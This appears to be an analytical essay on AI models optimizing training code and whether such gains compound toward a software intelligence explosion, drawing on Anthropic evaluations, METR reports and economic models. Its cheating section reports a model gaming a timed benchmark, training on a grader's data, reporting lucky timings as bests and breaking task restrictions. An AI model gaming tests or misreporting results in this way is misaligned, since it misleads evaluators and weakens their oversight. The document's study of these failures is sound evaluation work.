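The models are compared with a human expert's solution that runs four times as fast as the original code. Anthropic estimates that a person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4× speedup. Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model to exceed 4×, and by November Opus 4.5 had reached 16.53×.

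The table lists the scores from Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 (the report released with a new model), plus Anthropic's July score for Opus 5. The last column converts the newer scores into the time that a job originally lasting 1,000 seconds would take after the speedup.

| Model | Published earlier | On one fixed processor | Time left from 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× | 253 s |
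| Opus 4.1 | 2.84× | 3.34× | 299 s |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.55× | 153 s |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× | 61 s |
| Opus 4.6 | 30.09× | 30.75× | 33 s |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 22.33× | 35.52× | 28 s |
| Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× | 16 s |
| Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× | 20 s |
| Opus 4.8 | None | 32.64× | 31 s |
| Mythos 5 | None | 69.61× | 14 s |
| Opus 5 | None | 68.54× | 15 s |

There are two columns of scores because Anthropic found a fault in its test. The rented machines had several types of processor, each run used whichever type it was assigned, and the speedup depended on the type. Dividing by the original time doesn't cancel this out because, for example, an edit that spreads work over many cores gains more on a processor with more cores. In June Anthropic reran the test for all recent models on a single type of processor. Most scores rose, in one case by 59%, and some models changed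 rank. Sonnet 4.6 moved ahead of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 grew from 16% to 65%.

The often-quoted figure of about 52× for Mythos Preview comes from its own system card, which gives 51.91×. The June card lists the published score as 42.42×, and the new run gave 60.81×. The comparison with Opus 4 is still fairly consistent. Mythos Preview's speedup was between 14 and 17 times as large, depending on which scores we use.

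Opus 4.8's average score was well below that of Opus 4.7, the model before it. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that Opus 4.8 typically did one round of follow-up optimization, judged the result good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. The average therefore depends on persistence as well as skill, and a different instruction might have changed it a lot.

Large speedups also make small differences in time look big. Mythos 5 scored almost nine points higher than Mythos Preview, a gain more than twice Opus 4's entire score, but that would shorten our 1,000-second job only from 16 seconds to 14. Anthropic calls the difference between these two models moderate.

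### Slack in the starting code

These scores aren't real-world training speedups, because they depend mostly on slack, the time that the starting code wastes and better code could recover.

Suppose an agent knows three ways to speed up a training program and applies them to two versions of it, one naive and one that an engineer has already tuned.

| Edit | Naive code | Tuned code |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edits | 1,000 s | 22 s |
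| Replace slow loops with library routines for matrices | 100 s | 22 s (already done) |
| Use all the processor's cores | 22 s | 22 s (already done) |
| Stop copying each batch of data twice | 20 s | 20 s |
| Speedup | 50× | 1.1× |

Both programs finish equally fast, and the agent needed the same knowledge for each. It scores 50× on the first because nobody had made the easy edits yet. Code for a frontier training run is much closer to the second program. AlphaEvolve got its 1.23× speedup on the Gemini kernel after Google's experts had already tuned the code.

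Anthropic's own results show the same effect. In July 2026, Anthropic added a harder version of the test that starts from the already-optimized reference code. Mythos 5's speedup fell from 69.61× to 8.36×, and Opus 5's from 68.54× to 14.19×. If the new starting point is the expert's 4× solution, these scores correspond to about 33× and 57× over the original slow code, less than each model achieved when it started from that code. The optimized code may be harder to restructure. Anthropic also switched to a neutral prompt, which could have made the models stop sooner, and the published scores don't separate the two causes.

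Even the hard version has far more room for improvement than a program that many people have competed to speed up. Opus 4.8 achieved a 32.64× speedup on Anthropic's easy version, but when METR asked it to improve the NanoGPT speedrun record, it made training only about 1.5% faster.

On a large run, utilization sets a firmer limit on the possible speedup. Microsoft AI's run had 20% utilization, so better kernels could make it at most 5× faster. A test on a CPU also leaves out the network traffic and machine failures that slow down large runs.

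### Comparisons that the test supports

Every model gets the same code and the same checks, so the differences between models are meaningful even though the absolute numbers aren't. Anthropic recommends comparing the models with each other and with a person on the same task. In about a year, Claude's solutions went from slightly slower than the human expert's to many times faster. This is strong evidence that the models got better at optimizing a small program when the goal is fixed and a timer gives quick feedback.

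Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this part of research. That seems fair on this task if the comparison is with a person who has one working day, but the cards include only one human reference point, an estimate of how long a person would need to reach 4×. They give no estimate for 20× or 50×. A person with a full week would presumably get well beyond 4× on code with this much room for improvement.

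The easy version also no longer distinguishes the strongest models. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are within 2% of each other on it, while on the hard version Opus 5's speedup is 70% larger than Mythos 5's. Opus 5's lead may not carry over to other work. In Prime Intellect's optimizer experiments, Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, did better than Opus 5, though Fable 5's run lasted three times as long.

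### Kernel tasks

The same system cards report a second speed test, in which Claude optimizes a kernel. For this test, Anthropic reports the best speedup from several attempts instead of the average. It estimates that a person would need one hour to reach a 4× speedup, eight hours to reach 200× and 40 hours to reach 300×.

| Model | Best kernel speedup |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 252× |
| Opus 4.6 | 190× |
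| Mythos Preview | 399× |
| Opus 4.7 | 372× |
| Mythos 5 | 431× |
| Opus 5 | 449× |

The 399× speedup on the kernel and the 52× speedup on the training code are not directly comparable, because the kernel had more room for improvement. Anthropic estimates that a person needs one hour to reach 4× on the kernel and four to eight hours to reach 4× on the training code. Gains on the kernel also slow down quickly. By the same estimates, a person reaches 200× in eight hours, and the next 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. Claude's scores have flattened similarly, with Opus 5 only 13% above Mythos Preview.

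The scaffold (the program that prompts the model and runs its code) can affect the result about as much as the model does. Opus 4.6 reached a 190× speedup with the standard scaffold and 427× with an experimental one. That 2.2-fold increase is almost as large as the 2.4-fold increase from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 on the standard scaffold, so gaps of 10 or 20% between models are hard to interpret. A single best score also depends partly on luck, which may be why Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5.

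RE-Bench, an earlier test that METR published in November 2024, measured human performance directly instead of estimating it. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning research tasks. One task was to write a fast GPU kernel for a prefix sum, the running total of a list of numbers. An agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a faster kernel than any of the experts who tried. Another task, which closely resembles Anthropic's, was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing the script's behavior.

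RE-Bench also showed that the comparison between agents and human experts depends on how much time they have. Over all seven tasks, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. These were 2024 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them, but the pattern is still a reason to want human scores at several time budgets, which Anthropic's training-code test lacks.

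### Cheating, saturation and dropped tests

Some high scores on these tests didn't reflect real improvements. In the training-code test, Mythos Preview moved all the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. In a forecasting task, it found the data the grader used for scoring and trained its model on them. Anthropic hadn't seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the attempts its checks had flagged, and people reviewed every attempt that set a maximum score.

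Mythos Preview also reran code to get lucky timings during ordinary work at Anthropic. After optimizing a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. It recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. That 1.4% difference is negligible next to a 50× speedup, but it would turn a true 1.10× speedup into a reported 1.12×, so this practice matters most on well-tuned code, where the real gains are small.

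Anthropic had already dropped two versions of the kernel task by November 2025, both of which restricted the allowed optimizations. The scaffold repeatedly prompted the model about whether it could do more, and this often led it to break the restrictions. The grader didn't detect these violations, so the scores partly measured the model's willingness to ignore instructions. Anthropic kept using the unrestricted version, which didn't have this problem.

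The larger difficulty was that the models became too capable for the tests. Anthropic had designed the suite so that failure would be reassuring, since a model that failed these tasks probably couldn't speed up AI research much. A pass is much less informative, because a model can be excellent at short tasks with a clear score and still be poor at choosing what to work on. By April 2026 Anthropic no longer counted the suite as evidence that a model fell short of its risk thresholds, and it had stopped reporting the tasks scored from 0 to 1, on which recent models all looked alike. It kept reporting tasks without a maximum score, such as the two speed tests, for comparison.

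The models still fell short on one task, writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from only a specification and test cases. Anthropic equates passing 90% of the complex tests with 40 hours of human work, but Mythos 5 passed 85.3% and Opus 5, a month later, passed 80.9%. Opus 5 also did worse than Mythos 5 on the forecasting task, so even among the newest models, scores didn't rise on every task.

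In September Anthropic skipped the whole suite for Mythos 5.1 because the results no longer had much effect on its decisions. It instead reported scores on CoBench, a different internal test in which the model receives a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. CoBench tests diagnosis rather than optimization, so its scores can't extend the series that began with Opus 4.

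Outside testers have moved to code that leaves less room for improvement. When METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before its release, one of its five tasks was a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much larger jobs for the newest models, from November, including software migrations that its engineers couldn't otherwise have completed. Those jobs are closer to the real work of an AI company than a small program on a CPU, but it is much harder to say how long a person would have taken or how far an earlier Claude would have got.

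## Whether the gains compound

Gains compound only if a saving helps produce a model that then finds further savings. Savings can also add up to a lot without compounding. In Anthropic's test, newer Claude models find much larger speedups than older ones, but those speedups didn't help train the newer models.

### Stacking and feedback

If unrelated changes each cut training time by 1%, the cuts multiply. After n changes, the run takes 0.99ⁿ of its original time, so 69 changes halve it. This is stacking, and the speedup would be the same if people had found all 69 changes, because no change made another easier to find.

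With feedback, an early saving leads to a slightly better model, which finds later savings sooner. Removing the early saving would delay or prevent some of the later ones, whereas removing one of the 69 stacked changes would not affect the other 68.

A simple model shows what feedback would have to achieve. Suppose the first generation of models finds a gain g, and each later generation finds r times as much as the last. The gains are g, gr, gr² and so on, and if r is below 1 they add up to

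total gain ≈ g ÷ (1 − r)

If the first gain is 1% and r = 0.5, the total gain approaches 2% but never exceeds it. The table also uses a first gain of 1%.

| r | Gain in generation 5 | Gain in generation 10 | Training time saved after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.002% | 2.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.66% | 0.39% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 9.6% |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 5.2% | 23% |

At r = 1 the gains continue at a steady pace, and above 1 they accelerate until something stops them. In practice r would change from one generation to the next.

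An r above 1 also wouldn't prove feedback. Each generation of models benefits from more chips and more human research, so it might find larger savings than the last even if nobody had applied the earlier savings. In any case, Google has published only one such figure for Gemini, and calculating r takes at least two.

### The five premises

The case for compounding rests on five premises:

1. AI systems find changes that make training cheaper.
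2. Developers put the savings into better models.
3. Better models find more gains.
4. Enough gains remain.
5. No other input, such as experiments, chips or verification, becomes the limit.

All five have to hold at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes each link in such a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and multiplies the elasticities to get the strength of the whole loop. If one link passes on half of a change and the next passes on half of that, a quarter gets through. A single link with an elasticity close to zero stops the feedback, however strong the others are.

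### What a 1% saving is worth

AlphaEvolve's tiling rule made Gemini's training cheaper, so there is at least one documented case for the first premise. The obvious objection is that 1% is tiny compared with the progress that happens anyway. Developers need less computation each year to reach the same performance, and we can convert a saving into days of that ordinary progress:

days = 365 × ln(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ ln(yearly gain in compute efficiency)

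If compute efficiency triples every year, a 1% saving equals about 3.3 days of progress. Threefold is a common estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published estimates in which the required compute halves every six to eight months, so efficiency grows 2.8 to 4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

The newest published rate is slightly lower. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into a gain of about 2.5 times a year, which makes the 1% worth 4.0 days. That rate relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, not training them. For training, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually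 be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure than most estimates. It measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls as newer models come out. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and gets only 1.6 times.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Value of a 1% saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 7.8 days |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 4.0 days |
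| Common estimate | 3× | 3.3 days |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 1.6 days |
| MIRI | 60× | 0.9 days |

By any of these rates, AlphaEvolve's saving is worth about a week of progress or less. An agent would have to find about 109 separate cuts of 1% to match one year of threefold progress. The saving is worth even less if someone else would have found it anyway. For example, if Google's engineers would have written an equally good rule three months later, AlphaEvolve only gave Gemini the 1% saving three months early.

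The reply is that the tiling rule was one change to one kernel, and agents can work on the rest of the pipeline too. Karpathy's agent cut nanochat's training time by 11%. Nobody has shown that this saving carries over to a frontier model, but if it did, it would equal about 39 days of progress at the threefold rate.

### From savings to a better model

A developer can use a 1% saving to finish sooner, spend less or train a better model, but can't use the same saving for all three. If the run ends earlier, the next model arrives sooner but is no more capable.

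Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think developers mostly choose to make models more capable rather than cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was mainly a cheaper version of an existing model, while GPT-4 was more capable, and developers are generally much more excited about releases like GPT-4. Companies also use their best models in their own research.

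OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. A saving that applies only to final runs therefore affects about a tenth of that compute. A better kernel can make both more efficient if the experiments also use it.

Cunningham and colleagues measure how much a model improves with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past data, a model's score rises by about 4.5 points each time its training compute doubles. If saving compute has the same effect as adding it, a 1% saving adds about 0.07 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would take about 15 savings of 1% to match that gain.

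Even a tiny gain would eventually become large if r stayed above 1, so this doesn't refute compounding. But it makes the feedback very hard to observe, because no test could detect a difference of 0.07 points between two models that also differ in data, size and design.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes past improvements at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic progress raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Better methods may still offer plenty of gains, since the same study finds that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need to reach a given capability.

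### From a better model to more gains

There is good evidence that better models find more gains on a fixed task. In Costa and colleagues' experiment, each newer GPT model wrote faster code for matrix multiplication than the one before. On the NanoGPT speedrun, only the newer models' gains held up when METR repeated the measurements.

Running more copies of the same model helps much less. METR's agents found improvements early in the speedrun, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples. Once the pickers have taken all the fruit they can reach, more pickers of the same height don't help, but a taller one, like a more capable model, can reach more. So a saving probably gives only weak feedback unless it makes the model itself better, rather than just paying for more copies of today's agent.

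Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research directions. It says most AI research is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this kind of work. If Claude did this work, people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions, and each would guide far more work than before.

Automating most research work could make research much faster, but the gains wouldn't necessarily compound. If Claude took over 95% of the work and did it instantly, research would become at most 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law, and then stay at that speed. For the acceleration to continue, the share of work that only people can do has to keep shrinking.

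### The ceiling on faster computation

Whether enough gains remain depends on which kind of gain we mean. Faster computation has a hard ceiling, because no run can exceed 100% utilization:

largest possible speedup = 1 ÷ utilization

If a training run uses 40% of its chips' peak capacity, perfect kernels, compilers and communication would make it 2.5 times as fast. That speedup equals about ten months of ordinary progress at the threefold annual rate, and a developer can gain it only once. About 91 successive 1% cuts in training time would use it up. The practical limit is lower, because chips don't reach their advertised peak.

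New chips and model designs give kernel-writing agents more to optimize, as when a redesign lowered Microsoft AI's utilization. But an agent that restores the old utilization doesn't raise the maximum it can reach. Gains from faster computation can therefore accelerate for a while, but r must eventually fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and expect spurts where AI systems are good at improving one part of training but other parts limit the overall gain.

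Compute efficiency has no known limit comparable to a chip's published peak rate, because nobody knows the least computation that could produce a model of a given ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Gundlach likewise finds that most of the fall in training time came from reducing the number of operations, and that software that runs the same operations faster has contributed little.

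Eth and Davidson roughly compare the computation used in AI training with that used in human learning. They multiply an estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ operations per second, by the 10⁹ seconds (about 30 years) it takes to become a productive adult, which gives 10²⁴ operations. The largest training runs were approaching 10²⁶ when Eth and Davidson wrote, about a hundred times as many, and they expected later runs to use far more. The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and unlike a language model, a newborn's brain doesn't start from random settings. Training efficiency must have some limit, because a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of programs, but there is no particular reason to think that today's methods are close to it.

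### Gains that depend on scale

A more serious worry is that past efficiency gains may have depended on growing compute, because some methods save more in a large run than in a small one. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3×10¹⁶.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study, explains a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves about 2.6 for everything else. If that is right, researchers with a fixed number of chips would have seen very little of the progress. An AI system that found new methods might likewise need much more compute to benefit from them.

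There is reason to doubt this conclusion, because the study tested runs of up to 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, and it left out improvements in data, which Ho thinks explain a large part of recent progress. For example, DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues also argue that companies looked for methods that made use of growing compute because they had it. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers (or AI systems) would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

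### Returns to research

Even without a ceiling, improvements usually become harder to find. Economists describe this with a research-production model, which relates progress to research effort:

yearly improvement in A = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and δ is a constant. A λ below 1 means that some researchers duplicate each other's work. A positive β means that each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

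Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Dividing both sides by A then gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

The ratio λ ÷ β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Growth speeds up as the software improves if this ratio is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson also call this ratio r, but it differs from the r in the simple model above, which compares one generation's gain with the next.

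Eth and Davidson illustrate the condition with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. In one case, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, the second takes 6 and the third takes 18. The number of researchers doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. In the other, the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third takes 4.5, so the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If nothing interrupted this pattern, there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months. They call this accelerating case a software intelligence explosion, which physical limits would eventually end.

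Research gets harder in both versions, but in the one that accelerates, each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

Researchers estimate the returns for real software by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did this for several fields in their 2024 study and obtained 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for image recognition. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. The table takes these figures from Tadepalli's comparison and adds how the length of each doubling would change if AI systems did all the research.

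| Estimate | Returns | Range | Each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 28% shorter |
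| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Unchanged to 41% shorter |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but nearly all the ranges include 1. Eth and Davidson draw heavily on the work of Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, as do Davidson and Houlden, so the estimates aren't independent. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's results for other fields ran from 1.1 for linear programming to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe that study's evidence for accelerating returns as imperfect and mixed.

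Measuring research effort is also difficult. For image recognition, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho counted the people who had published papers in the field, which treats every author as equally productive. Eth and Davidson raise their estimate above the measured values because the measurements leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They suggest that each of these could double the returns.

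Progress could be fast at first even if returns were below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if full automation made software double in its first month and returns were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in the first year, and then progress would slow considerably.

### Experiments as a bottleneck

All these estimates come from a period when researchers had more compute every year. If progress needs experiments as well as ideas, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips may spend most of their time waiting for results.

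Whitfill and Wu use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well research labor can replace compute. The table shows how research effort changes in their formula when labor grows and compute stays fixed, assuming that the two start out equally important.

| σ | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× the effort | 1.98× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
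| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× |

When σ is below 1, compute limits research no matter how many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improves, in which case a fixed group of human researchers could have set one off. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible. When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is, as before, that the returns to research exceed 1.

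Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, from spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives σ = 2.58, which means that labor can replace compute fairly easily. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to the size of a frontier model became more expensive. When they counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they got σ = −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

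The data are too limited to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and they warn that the one based on frontier experiments could be badly wrong. The more optimistic estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of compute another way.

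The practical disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that researchers can often predict a large run from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that better software makes frontier runs more effective to the same degree, so if researchers need experiments near the frontier, the number they can run doesn't rise. Eth and Davidson have the better case on kernels, because timing one takes seconds. Whether their case holds for a learning-rate schedule or a new model design depends largely on whether the results of small runs hold at larger scale.

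### Chips, people and coordination

Anthropic lists chip manufacturing, electricity grids and the links between chips as possible limits on AI progress, and a faster kernel would remove none of them. But better models bring in money that buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so. The economic loop would probably be slower, because companies have to build factories and data centers.

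Verification is a more immediate problem when models improve their own training. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. Amazon's kernel-writing agents already had to queue for GPUs to time their kernels. Automatic checks can handle some of the verification, but not every change that passes them is safe to use in a training run.

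Even with enough chips and automatic checks, large numbers of AI researchers have to divide up their work and combine the results. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Phil Trammell argues that this need for coordination could delay an explosion after AI systems have taken over all the research. Most models of an explosion leave coordination out or reduce it to a single number, λ.

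### Estimates for the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine the links into one condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no extra people or chips:

returns to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of compute efficiency > 1

The calculation uses a value of 1 for the returns to research effort, because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. The last factor is 6.5, the number of points gained on the capabilities index each time efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). The condition then holds if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive.

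They base the actual figure on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. They roughly estimate that this model was about 16 points ahead of the one available when coding agents first appeared, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop therefore has a strength of about 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6. In terms of the tiling rule, a 1% saving adds 0.07 index points, which adds about 0.6% to research effort. Research effort would have to grow by 1% to keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

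A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. In a model with constant elasticities, a strength of 0.6 eventually makes progress 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop. But progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. If compute efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the returns rise to about 2.1 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 7% per point, just below the estimated gain of 9%. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity figure is very likely too high. If the true figure were twofold, the gain would be only about 4% per point, below either threshold. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold since companies began running large numbers of coding agents, which would lower the returns. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that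 the loop is too weak at present but appears to be getting stronger.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that this calculation combines. Efficiency determines how many AI researchers a given set of chips can run, and capability determines what share of research tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion requires returns above 1 for both.

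Faster inference kernels let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, an effect that the definition of a self-applied gain leaves out.

Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He derives the capability figure from METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete and an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks. He then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and in 49% of the draws both returns exceeded 1. He warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges are partly a matter of judgment.

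Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The model does not account for the compute that experiments need, so a shortage of it could still prevent an explosion in any of those draws.

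## Measured acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI

If AI systems already help build better AI systems, the effect should be visible at the companies that use them most. Anthropic has published figures on how much work its staff do with Claude, and in autumn 2026 it let outside researchers examine how fast its models improve. OpenAI has published a record of how well its models predict text. All these figures cover far more than kernels and training recipes, so they are at best indirect evidence that gains from models improving their own training are compounding.

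### Anthropic's labor figures

Before Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

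Anthropic thinks both numbers are too high. The eightfold figure measures lines of code, so the company calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The poll avoids this problem because it covered only the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, but it relies on their own guesses. Anthropic expects the true figure in March was somewhat below four.

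METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was too small, the answer choices were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

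Faster coding doesn't speed up an engineer's whole job by the same amount. Suppose an engineer spends 70% of the time writing code and 30% reviewing other people's. If Claude makes the writing eight times as fast and the reviewing takes as long as before, the engineer gets through the same work 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/8) ≈ 2.6 times as fast. In practice there is also more code to review, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now checks proposed changes too, and Anthropic calculates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

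Anthropic also tested whether Claude can help steer research. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. This sample favored the models because Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. On 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

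### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can write far more code without its models improving any faster. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether its models were improving faster, and published the results on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw scores for unreleased models but couldn't freely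 use those models or Anthropic's internal systems.

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyze it | 1.1–2.9× |
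| Including models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4×. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

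METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. The main estimate puts Anthropic's pace of progress at 1.9 times the old one. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one, so AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR thinks other factors probably played a part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

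The 80% covers all the ways AI helps, including debugging, data analysis and running experiments, and METR doesn't divide it among the stages of training. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the acceleration comes from gains like AlphaEvolve's tiling rule and how much from people finishing their ordinary work sooner. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

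### What Anthropic withheld

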